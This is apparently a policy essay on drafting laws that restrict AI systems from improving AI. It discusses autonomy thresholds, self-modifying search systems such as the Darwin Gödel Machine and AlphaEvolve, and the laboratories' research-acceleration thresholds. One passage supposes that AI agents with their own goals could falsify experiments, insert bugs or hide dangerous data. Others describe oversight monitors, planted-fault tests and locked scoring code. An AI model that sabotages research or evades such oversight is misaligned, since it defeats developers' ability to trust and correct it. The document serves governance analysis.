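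*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. In the paper, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as meaningful human approval. Their abstract also restates the Beijing red line with a different scope. It applies the line to a system that improves "itself or other AI systems", which would include a strong model that trains a weaker one. The original covers new systems only if they are at least about as capable as the system that made them.

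They don't define meaningful approval, but one of their four recommendations could partly replace it. They argue that by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, its developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains its systems, tests them and establishes that they are safe. Developers should also not rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. One worry is that agents with goals of their own could falsify experiments, insert bugs or hide dangerous material in training data. A reviewer who approves a change in 2.4 minutes without understanding it would satisfy a rule that requires approval but not one that requires understanding. However, understanding is harder to prove in court, since lawyers could argue at length about which details are safety-critical and how thoroughly someone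 understood them.

The other recommendations cover tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power (for instance, by starting unauthorised training runs), quick disclosure of catastrophic risks to governments, and protection against theft of the software. The last two should be in place before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Clymer and colleagues also say that agents have automated "most" of a company's research and engineering if losing them would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. For example, if a laboratory's output would fall by 60% without agents and by 45% without half of those staff, agents have automated most of its work. The workshop meant its thresholds to help people communicate, not to trigger any action. This one would work badly as the trigger for an autonomy ban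 because a company can depend heavily on AI without giving it much autonomy. A person might still choose every experiment and read every line of code.

### What happens when people choose and AI does the rest

A ban could let AI systems run experiments but require people to choose them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, gives some idea of what would be lost. It divides AI research between two roles. A Researcher decides which experiments to run and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. A Coder writes the code, runs it on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and reports back. The Coder was always the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison.

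The eight tasks included selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Twenty AI models took the role of Researcher, usually with six attempts per task. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, also took this role, but they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

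Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how efficiently they used the chip. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

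A rule that people must choose the experiments would permit the arrangement the human experts used, with a person as the Researcher and an AI system as the Coder, but forbid the same arrangement with Opus 5.5 as the Researcher. On these tasks, complying would take about 2.3 times as much chip time to reach the same result and cost about 32 times as much money. An average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. If the recent trend continues, companies will have a growing incentive to let a model choose the experiments and have a person sign off on them.

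Dividing the roles has little effect on the multiplier by itself. It was 0.80 when Opus 4.8 did both jobs and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, and the difference could easily be chance. But the division alone wouldn't let an inspector check whether a person or a model had made the choices, because the instructions had the same form either way and the Coder wasn't told their source. A regulator would need a reliable record of who wrote the instructions.

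Even choosing experiments can involve different degrees of novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. None contained an invented component. Most of the less efficient runs used existing recipes with tuned settings, while most of the more efficient ones combined published components. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations, and 8% changed a component. A model can therefore be better than experts at directing this kind of research without inventing anything, and a ban on AI "inventing" training methods would not cover that work.

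Models would probably direct research less well at a frontier laboratory than they did on the benchmark. The tasks ran on one chip, had quick, clear scores, and used problems that a person had already chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop might be due to chance.

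Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. On this evidence, a person may add more by deciding which results to trust than by choosing each experiment.

### How much the laboratories have delegated

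In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), that figure is for August, up from below 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

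A ban's effect would therefore depend heavily on which level of autonomy it named. A ban on only the research that AI carries out with no human involvement would have stopped none of the work that Anthropic measured in August. A ban on research that AI leads would have stopped about a quarter of that work, and one that covered collaboration would have stopped nearly all of it.

These levels are also hard to measure. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. According to 凤凰网, Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels of automation. This may be a reasonable way to track a trend, but a court would be unlikely to let one AI system decide how autonomous another had been, especially if the defendant made both.

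METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from August to October. According to the website Globaia's summary, METR found that AI speeds up researchers but can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. A public trial would raise the same conflict over confidential evidence.

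Figures on how much code AI writes are easier to find, but they don't show much about autonomy because they don't show who decided what the code should do. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve the code. Claude writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, where engineers direct and review the work, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

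Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude's coding tool, found that in a typical session people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. A ban on AI choosing the methods would therefore cover many of these sessions if the code was for training AI, while a ban on AI choosing the goals would exclude most of them. The study also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A law that measured autonomy by counting human instructions would therefore rate an expert's session as more autonomous than a beginner's.

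Human oversight may involve very little human reading. Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a person, 凤凰网 reports. Another system checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. These systems look for dangerous behaviour and don't replace code review, and reading everything would be impossible. But the company could fairly call this human oversight even though people see almost none of what the agents do.

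### Naming the decision that stays human

A drafter can avoid the word "autonomous" by stating which decision a person has to make. The following clause is an illustration and comes from no bill:

> No developer shall train a frontier model using a change to the model's design, data or training method that an AI system proposed, unless a named employee first decides to adopt the change and records what it does and why she accepts it. She may approve a range of settings in advance if she records what every setting in the range does.

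Under this clause, software may run overnight, and agents may choose experiments on small models. The law applies when a result is about to affect a frontier model. That leaves far fewer decisions to check than a rule covering every experiment, and it assigns people to judge results, a task at which the experts in TasteVal still had an advantage.

Ordinary tuning stays legal because the engineer can describe a range of learning rates in one sentence. The RECIPE trick, in which a tuner picks among 10,000 AI-written training programs by number, is much harder to use because someone would have to record what each program does. The clause would not satisfy everyone who wants a ban, since agents could still spend months improving one another on small models. The UK draft would intervene earlier, before each material stage.

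The laboratory with 2,000 changes a day could still try to appear compliant by having its agents write the explanations and its ten reviewers sign them. A minimum reading time of 20 minutes per change wouldn't prevent this. The reviewers could handle only 240 changes a day, so the laboratory would bundle its 2,000 changes into 200 packages. A regulator could look for reviewers who never reject anything, but reviewers could start rejecting changes at random.

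Planting faults would be a better test. Airport security agencies already do something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-rays that screeners watch. Suppose an inspector secretly adds 50 faulty changes to the 10,000 that reviewers see in a five-day week, and removes any planted ones they approve before training begins. Reviewers who approve everything catch none. Reviewers who reject 10% at random catch about five, but also reject about 1,000 of the other changes. Reviewers who read the changes might catch 30 while rejecting far fewer sound ones. The inspector would compare the rejection rates for planted and other changes, which would be about equal over time if reviewers rejected at random.

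The reviewers might pass the test by asking another AI system to find the faults. This could improve the review, but a person would then be making the decision only in name. The inspector could therefore also pick 20 approved changes and ask the employees who signed them to explain, without AI, what the changes do and what evidence supports them. This would test, for that sample, whether the employees have the understanding that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

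Neither test has a natural pass mark, so the regulator would have to set one in advance. The penalty for failing should probably fall on the company rather than the reviewer, even if she signed the changes, because the company decided that she had 2.4 minutes for each.

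## Defining the banned conduct by openness of search

A drafter could base the ban on what the software has to choose from, rather than on who makes the research decisions, as an autonomy test does. Software could search among options that people fixed in advance, but open-ended search would be illegal. A tuner could then run all night without approval, as long as it stayed within the range its engineer had set. This fits the common intuition that a tuner picks a learning rate from a range, while a research agent may come up with something nobody had thought of.

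### The four parts of a search

An automated search has a space *S* of candidates, an objective *f* that scores them, a proposal rule *π*, and a budget of *N* trials. At each step, *π* takes the earlier candidates and their scores and picks a new candidate *c* from *S*, which the software then tests. The recorded score is *f*(*c*) plus some noise, because identical training runs rarely score exactly the same. After *N* trials, the software returns the best candidate. If an engineer's program tries twenty learning rates at random, *S* is the range of rates, *f* is how well the trained model does on held-out data, *π* doesn't use earlier results, and *N* is 20.

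Li treats each language model in the two agents that studied dashcam videos as a proposal rule. The rule can matter a lot even if the search space stays the same. After 50 experiments, the agents' best model scored 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for random choices from the same space.

The space determines which designs a search can reach at all. In *Structuring Open-Ended NAS*, Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026) call an architecture search closed if it combines building blocks that experts chose beforehand. They call it open-ended if a language model writes the network's source code, since it can then invent new blocks. A legislature might put the distinction like this, in an invented clause:

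> No person shall use an automated search to improve an AI system unless people fixed the search space before the search began.

### Three searches from 2016 to 2025

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small neural network, called the controller, to design image classifiers layer by layer. Each layer applies a set of filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image. The controller chose each filter's height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chose which earlier layers fed into each new one. Zoph and Le set these options, decided when to add layers and chose how to train each network.

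The objective was accuracy on 5,000 images that the networks had not trained on. After each batch of results, a standard formula adjusted the controller's weights to make the choices behind accurate networks more likely. The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 training at a time. The best design misclassified 3.65% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best network of a similar type.

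Four years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of the menus. Its candidates were whole learning algorithms, written as short programs with one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. Each instruction used one of 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. People fixed the operations, the three-part structure and the objective, and the search chose the instructions, their order and their number. It repeatedly copied a good program, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

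Nearly all such programs are useless. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method. But the search, starting from empty programs and using only operations that simple neural networks need, rediscovered a two-layer network and the procedure for training it. With a wider choice of operations, it evolved an algorithm that told pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by people.

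*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the third system, a coding agent that rewrites itself. The agent is a Python program that gives a language model instructions and tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version of the agent. That version reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks and archives it if the copy can still edit code.

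People fixed the tasks, the archive, the formula for picking earlier versions and the language model's weights, but the agent could change anything in its own code. Later versions could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and could try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The researchers suggested that a future version could rewrite its own training script and update the language model, but they didn't try this.

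### What the 2026 successors set free

Some later systems changed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had kept fixed. The original used a handwritten procedure to turn test results into an instruction about what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The new system improved about as much at coding as the original. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers, reaching a median accuracy of 71%, while the original stayed at zero unless people customised it for the task. The evaluation stayed fixed and, in the main experiments, so did the formula for picking earlier versions.

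According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent compare several agents' attempts at the same task before it edits itself. Scores have also risen, partly because language models have improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a successor that solves 78.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks.

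*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents HADA, a system that combines self-editing with AutoML-Zero's aim of starting from almost nothing. It begins with a basic template for a learned optimiser, in which a neural network steers the search for a solution to a mathematical problem. One agent rewrites the optimiser's code, while a second rewrites both agents' instructions. After 100 rounds, the resulting optimisers beat human-designed ones on three types of problem.

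### A million candidates and 10⁹⁴⁰

The difficulty with the invented clause becomes clear when we count the candidates. A tuner with six settings and ten possible values for each has 10⁶ = 1,000,000 candidates. Researchers count architectures the same way. *pTNAS* (2024) gives the example of a network with six layers, each with one of five widths, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 designs.

Suppose a language model writes programs of 200 tokens (the fragments of text that such models read and write) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. Almost all of them are gibberish, but the space is finite, and an engineer can fix it in advance by writing "any program of 200 tokens". The clause would therefore allow an agent to write any training code within that length. A realistic limit on length would not help much. Yu and colleagues capped their model's output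 at 20,000 tokens, which is plenty of room to redesign a training program.

A clause can't solve this by banning searches of large spaces, because ordinary training searches a large space for good weights. A small language model with 50 million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 800 million possible settings, a number with about 240 million digits. Searching an infinite space can be harmless too, since the range of learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 contains infinitely many numbers.

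The important difference is expressiveness, meaning what the candidates in a space can represent. The tuner's million candidates are all versions of one training program. A 200-token program can download and run a much longer one, or query a language model for a better design, so limiting its length hardly limits what it can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, which is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. AutoML-Zero's language was much more restricted. Its programs couldn't contain loops or function calls, or represent convolution, the sliding-filter operation that Zoph and Le's networks relied on. Unless a clause limits expressiveness in a similar way, the words "fixed in advance" exclude almost nothing.

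The word "people" in the clause causes a separate problem. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, by Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), introduces AgentNAS, which beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks. In AgentNAS, a language model designs a network and divides it into as many as 20 slots, with up to eight interchangeable modules for each. A conventional search then looks for the best combination. The language model, rather than a person, fixes the space before this conventional search begins. A company could have an employee approve each space with a click and argue that a person had fixed it.

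### Capping the number of candidates

A simple fix is to cap the number of candidates, but the drafter has to decide whether to count possible candidates or those the software tests. The table gives both numbers for five searches. The numbers of possible candidates are calculated from the published menus.

| Search | Possible candidates | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tuner (TPE) with 14 settings, in Ferreira and colleagues | About 6 × 10¹³, with ten values for each numerical setting | About 317 per run |
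| Zoph and Le's architecture search | About 5 × 10⁵⁸ for 15 layers | 12,800 |
| AutoML-Zero | Any program in its restricted language | 2,000 to 10,000 a second on each processor core |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any agent written in Python | 80 |
| AgentNAS | About 10¹⁸ combinations of modules | At most 320 |

A cap of a million possible candidates would ban the conventional tuner. A cap of 1,000 tests would allow the tuner, but it would also allow the Darwin Gödel Machine and ban the 2016 architecture search. Language models propose better candidates than random changes do, so they need fewer tests. A cap on tests therefore restricts crude methods most and would restrict AI systems less as they improved. The 1,000-test cap would also ban a student from trying 2,000 settings on a model that trains in one second.

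Inspectors could check the number of tests fairly easily. Each of Ferreira and colleagues' trials took five minutes, so one chip could complete at most 288 in a day, not counting those that crashed early. A company that reported 50 such trials but used enough chip time for 5,000 would have to explain the difference. But a company could divide one search into ten and claim a separate allowance for each. The law would also have to define what counts as a candidate. Li's system generated 42,042 configurations but ran only a quarter of them to completion.

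### Banning candidates that are programs

A drafter could instead limit expressiveness directly by banning searches whose candidates are programs. The ban would cover AutoML-Zero, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, but not ordinary tuning.

Some evidence suggests that this definition would restrict the right thing. Ferreira and colleagues compared language models with 0.8 billion and 27 billion weights as tuners. When the models could change only the 14 settings, the larger one did barely better, reaching 0.9904 bits per byte compared with 0.9908 (lower is better). When they could rewrite the training code, the smaller model reached 0.9910 and the larger one 0.9814, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better still. The freedom to write code therefore seems to help more capable models more. It didn't yet give an advantage over TPE in that March 2026 study, but models have improved a good deal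 since.

The ban would also cover some routine work. An agent that tries three fixes for a crashed training run and keeps the one that works is searching among programs. It's also unclear what counts as a program. In a second experiment, Zoph and Le's controller assembled a formula for part of a language model from operations such as addition and multiplication. A lawyer could call this formula either a program or an architecture. A company could also hide programs by representing them as numbers, as the RECIPE setting does.

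A narrower version would allow only programs written in a restricted language approved by a regulator. *OPTScientist*, by Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), suggests how this might work. Its agents design optimisers for training language models, but must write them in a small, purpose-built language. A compiler, which is software that checks and translates programs, rejects any that break the language's rules. The search still found an optimiser that beat Muon, a strong existing one, in the researchers' tests. An inspector could read the list of allowed operations and run the compiler on every candidate in the company's records, which is far easier than deciding how autonomous an agent was.

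But the language can grow during the search. If the search stalls, one of OPTScientist's agents can request a new operation, so the law would have to require a person to approve each addition. The current system adds only shorthand that expands into existing operations, and it can't rewrite the compiler. A more ambitious system might add an operation that runs any Python file, which would make the restriction meaningless.

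A restricted language can also be more powerful than it looks. AutoML-Zero rediscovered how to train a neural network, even though the researchers had excluded derivatives, the mathematics usually used to explain such training. A regulator could examine all 65 operations in its language and still not foresee this.

### Requiring a person to describe every option

The law could require that a person be able to describe every option in the space. The work this takes depends on the number of parts, not the number of combinations, so the tuner with a million candidates needs only six sentences, one for each setting. AgentNAS can have about 10¹⁸ combinations, but they come from at most 160 modules. An engineer who spent 20 minutes on each module could read them all in about 53 hours. The requirement would therefore give people more control over a space that a language model designed than an approval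 click would.

But describing the parts of a search space may reveal little about the candidates built from them. The operations in AutoML-Zero are easy to describe, but to understand the programs that evolved from them, Real and colleagues had to remove redundant instructions and disable sections of code to see which ones mattered. Without this analysis, they couldn't tell whether a particular variable was acting as the learning rate. If the law requires a description only of the parts, even a search space of all Python programs would qualify, since Python's manual describes every instruction. If it requires a separate description of each complete candidate, no one could lawfully search a space of 5 × 10⁵⁸ architectures.

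The requirement could also ban harmless choices, such as picking a random seed. A seed is a number that determines the pseudorandom choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Engineers often try several, but nobody can predict how the results of seed 417 will differ from those of seed 418. To avoid this, the law would have to require only a description of what a setting controls, not a prediction of its effect.

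An inspector could ask the responsible engineer to explain ten random candidates from the declared space, just as an inspector could sample approved changes under an autonomy test. The engineer should be able to explain a learning rate of 0.03 or a module she has read, but she could say only that a random sequence of 200 tokens is probably not a working program. The inspector should also sample candidates that the search actually tested, because those are the most likely to work in ways nobody expected.

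### Locking the objective and the search rule

Finally, the law could forbid the software from changing its objective or its proposal rule. This would target systems that redesign their own search, whatever they are searching for. Taken literally, though, it would ban Zoph and Le's 2016 architecture search. They wrote that their controller "will learn to improve its search over time", and each update to its weights changed what it would propose next. A literal reading would also cover TPE, which updates its model of good and bad settings after every trial.

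*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes the rules that govern a system's behaviour, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria for judging the changes. The controller's weights are a rule, the formula that updates them is a mechanism, and accuracy is the criterion. A better clause would allow changes to the weights but not to the formula or the measure of accuracy. It would prohibit Hyperagents and HADA, which rewrite the instructions or code that guide their later changes.

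Whether this definition would cover the original Darwin Gödel Machine depends on where the law draws the boundary of the system. The outer program, which picks earlier versions and runs the tests, never changes, so a company could say the search rule is locked. But each agent writes the next one, so a prosecutor could reply that the agent is part of the rule. Koch argues that any claim of self-modification must state which system it is about, and a statute would need to do the same. It could define the search rule as all the software that helps produce the next candidate.

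An inspector can easily check that locked code has not changed. Before the search begins, the company gives the inspector a cryptographic hash of the scoring and search code, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if the code does. Afterwards the inspector recalculates the hash and compares the two. The scoring code should also be out of the agents' reach. In Yu and colleagues' system, the project that the agents edit includes the testing procedure, although each version is meant to go through the same evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each change to the agent's code, so an inspector could see when and how it changed.

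The hash would be less informative if the proposal rule were a large language model, because the model can change its approach completely after reading the results so far, without any change to its weights or code. A lock on the rule would therefore allow an agent that never edits itself to rewrite another model's entire training program. The script-rewriting agent that Ferreira and colleagues tested already works this way. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), others have extended such loops to later stages of training language models and to the software that runs them. To cover this work, a drafter would have to limit what the agent may write as well as lock how it searches.

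## Defining the banned conduct by recursive gain

A legislature could ban using AI to improve AI only when the gain makes the improver better at producing the next gain, whatever search method it uses. An ordinary tuner would remain legal. It may find good learning rates for a thousand models, but its own code stays the same and it gets no better at tuning the next one. A language model that helps build its own replacement could be covered, because the replacement takes over the job of improving and may do it better.

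A definition based on recursive gain matches the feedback loop that supporters of a ban fear more closely than a test of autonomy or open-ended search does. It also covers cases that an autonomy test would miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes one possible future in which people still choose the research directions and judge the results, but AI does so much of the remaining work that the company's efficiency compounds. A rule requiring people to make the decisions would allow this.

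Companies disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that AI was "not there yet". OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, published the same month, used the term for AI development "accelerated by AI" and reported early signs of it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews that proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A ban's reach would depend heavily on which company's meaning it adopted, just as it would depend on the choice between Fist and colleagues' broad and narrow definitions.

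### When growth feeds on itself

A simple growth model shows how much the two meanings differ. Suppose an AI system's capability, *C*, grows at the rate d*C*/d*t* = *kCʳ*, where *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one, so there is no recursive gain. If *r* is above 0, growth speeds up as capability rises, but the growth pattern depends on whether *r* is below, equal to, or above 1. The table starts from *C* = 1 and sets *k* at 1 per year.

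| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months | Capability becomes infinite after 24 months |

Every row includes recursive gain, but only the last describes an explosion. Research may have an *r* below 1 if good ideas get harder to find or researchers have to wait for chips. Fist and colleagues give both as reasons why even full automation of AI research might only keep capability growing at its current pace.

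The same thing can happen with generations of models. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each generation speeds up development by a further factor of 1.1, so the second takes 10.9 months and the third 9.9. Infinitely many generations would take 12 ÷ (1 − 1/1.1) = 132 months, or eleven years. The first ten take 81 months, the next ten take 31, and the fiftieth takes about three and a half days. If each generation also doubles capability, *r* is about 1.14.

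Something the model leaves out, such as the time needed to build data centres, would slow the process down long before the eleven years are up. The result also depends on every generation bringing the same 1.1-fold gain. If only the first did, each later generation would take 10.9 months, and infinitely many would take forever. A court looking at one improvement can't tell whether the gain will recur.

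### AlphaEvolve's one per cent

Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a real but small case of recursive gain. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to evolve programs, building on the versions that score well. Google used it on a kernel, a small program that runs one basic calculation on a chip. This one multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts each grid into tiles, and a rule chooses their size.

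AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule. Google collected the grid shapes that its engineers used, let AlphaEvolve work on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put the new rule into use, and the white paper calls this a new case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process".

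Speeding up the kernel further would save little more training time. If it runs 23% faster, it takes about 19% less time, so it can have accounted for only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Even a version that took no time at all would save only about 5%. To save 1% in every generation, Google would have to keep finding new parts of the process to improve. Even if it did, generations that start at 12 months and shrink by 1% each time would need 100 years to reach the point that the earlier series reached in eleven.

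It is also debatable whether this gain returned to the improver. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose weights did not change. The benefit went to Gemini models that Google trained afterwards. If Google used the saving to finish training sooner, those models were available a little earlier but were no better at writing kernels. If it trained them for longer instead, they may have been slightly better. A prosecutor could call either result recursive, while Google's lawyers would accept only the second.

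The feedback could become stronger as models improve, because a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. In tests on a mathematical problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers replaced its mix of models with a single small one. The saving in engineers' time may also matter more than the 1%, though it is hard to quantify. The white paper compares a few days of automated experiments with several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) compares them with weeks.

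AlphaEvolve's other results show how much a ban on *any* recursive gain would cover. It wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future AI chip, an improvement that Google's design tools later found independently. Both results help Google train its next models. Under such a ban, an engineer who used AI to schedule jobs for an email service could break the law, because the capacity she freed might go to AI research.

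### What a threshold has to count

To leave out such cases, a drafter would need a threshold, as in this invented clause:

> A developer must not use an AI system to improve a frontier model if the developer expects, or ought to expect, the improvement to shorten the development of the next frontier model by more than 10%.

The kernel is well below this limit. But if the developer finds eleven separate improvements that each save 1%, the total saving is 10.5%. If the law counts each improvement separately, the developer can divide almost any project into lawful pieces. If the law adds them up over a year, the first ten are legal and the eleventh is a crime, even though it may be the least harmful. Penalising the company for the total would be fairer than prosecuting the engineer who happened to finish last.

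The clause also handles tuning poorly. Suppose a conventional tuner finds settings that get the next frontier model ready 12% sooner, and the company then uses that model to write most of the code for the one after. The tuner hasn't changed, but the company has a better improver earlier. Almost any improvement to a general-purpose model feeds back into development this way, because its developers use the model in their own work. The tuner and the self-replacing model are clearly different only if the law is applied to one program at a time.

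A drafter could require the gain to reach the particular system that made the improvement, or that system's replacement. The ban would then not cover tuners. But a company could freeze one strong model, have it design every new model for sale, and never replace it. The ban would not apply because the frozen model would gain nothing, even though it might speed up progress considerably. This loophole probably becomes less useful as models improve, because the company would eventually want a better model to do the design work.

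### Thresholds that laboratories wrote for themselves

The thresholds for AI research in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy define a dangerous level of research by what it achieves. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, but the earlier wording is useful to a drafter because it gives a numerical rate of progress.

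| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help that a model gives each OpenAI researcher | The researchers' position in 2024 | As much as a very good mid-career research engineer working as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time for a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time, sustained for several months |
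| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Work that a model can fully automate | An entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely | The whole job |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Growth in effective compute for the world's most capable model | The average from 2018 to 2024 | Two years' growth in one |

A research agent that outperforms human scientists would also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, and such an agent could appear before any measured acceleration. The first and third rows describe capable assistants and workers, and neither requires that the model's work improve the model itself. The second and fourth rows come much closer to defining recursive gain.

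Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. Its threshold is twice that rate of progress, meaning two years' growth in one, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. OpenAI's threshold is five times the old rate of progress.

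Both companies compare progress with a fixed period in the past. If research speeds up by 30% every year, its pace passes twice the fixed baseline in the third year and five times in the seventh, though the increase over the previous year never looks alarming. Such a steady acceleration would never trigger a law that used last year's pace as its baseline.

A job is a less stable baseline because its tasks change. An entry-level researcher at Anthropic in 2026 spends much of her day directing Claude, and may do little of what her predecessor did in 2024. If the company removes each task from the job description once Claude can do it, Claude may never fully automate the job. A statute could describe the job as it was in 2024, but within a few years a court would be relying on people's memories of it.

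Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Suppose that people's work takes up 40% of a development cycle and waiting for chips takes up the other 60%. If people work four times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 70% of its old length, and progress is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if people's work took no time at all, progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, still below both companies' thresholds.

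Under these policies, which were not meant as criminal law, a company that passes a threshold must strengthen its safeguards. If OpenAI passes its Critical threshold, it must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Each company judges for itself whether it has passed a threshold and can correct its assessment later.

### Gains show up late

OpenAI's second trigger also shows that a ban based on measured gain can apply late, only after the loop has run several times. The trigger requires a new generation to take one fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) "sustainably for several months". To confirm a four-week pace for that long, OpenAI would have to watch the process produce at least three new generations.

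Even afterwards, the measurements can conflict. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the capability scores of eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't prove that the acceleration had stopped, but a court could reach a different verdict depending on which model it considered. Fist and colleagues add that Epoch AI, which runs independent benchmarks, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

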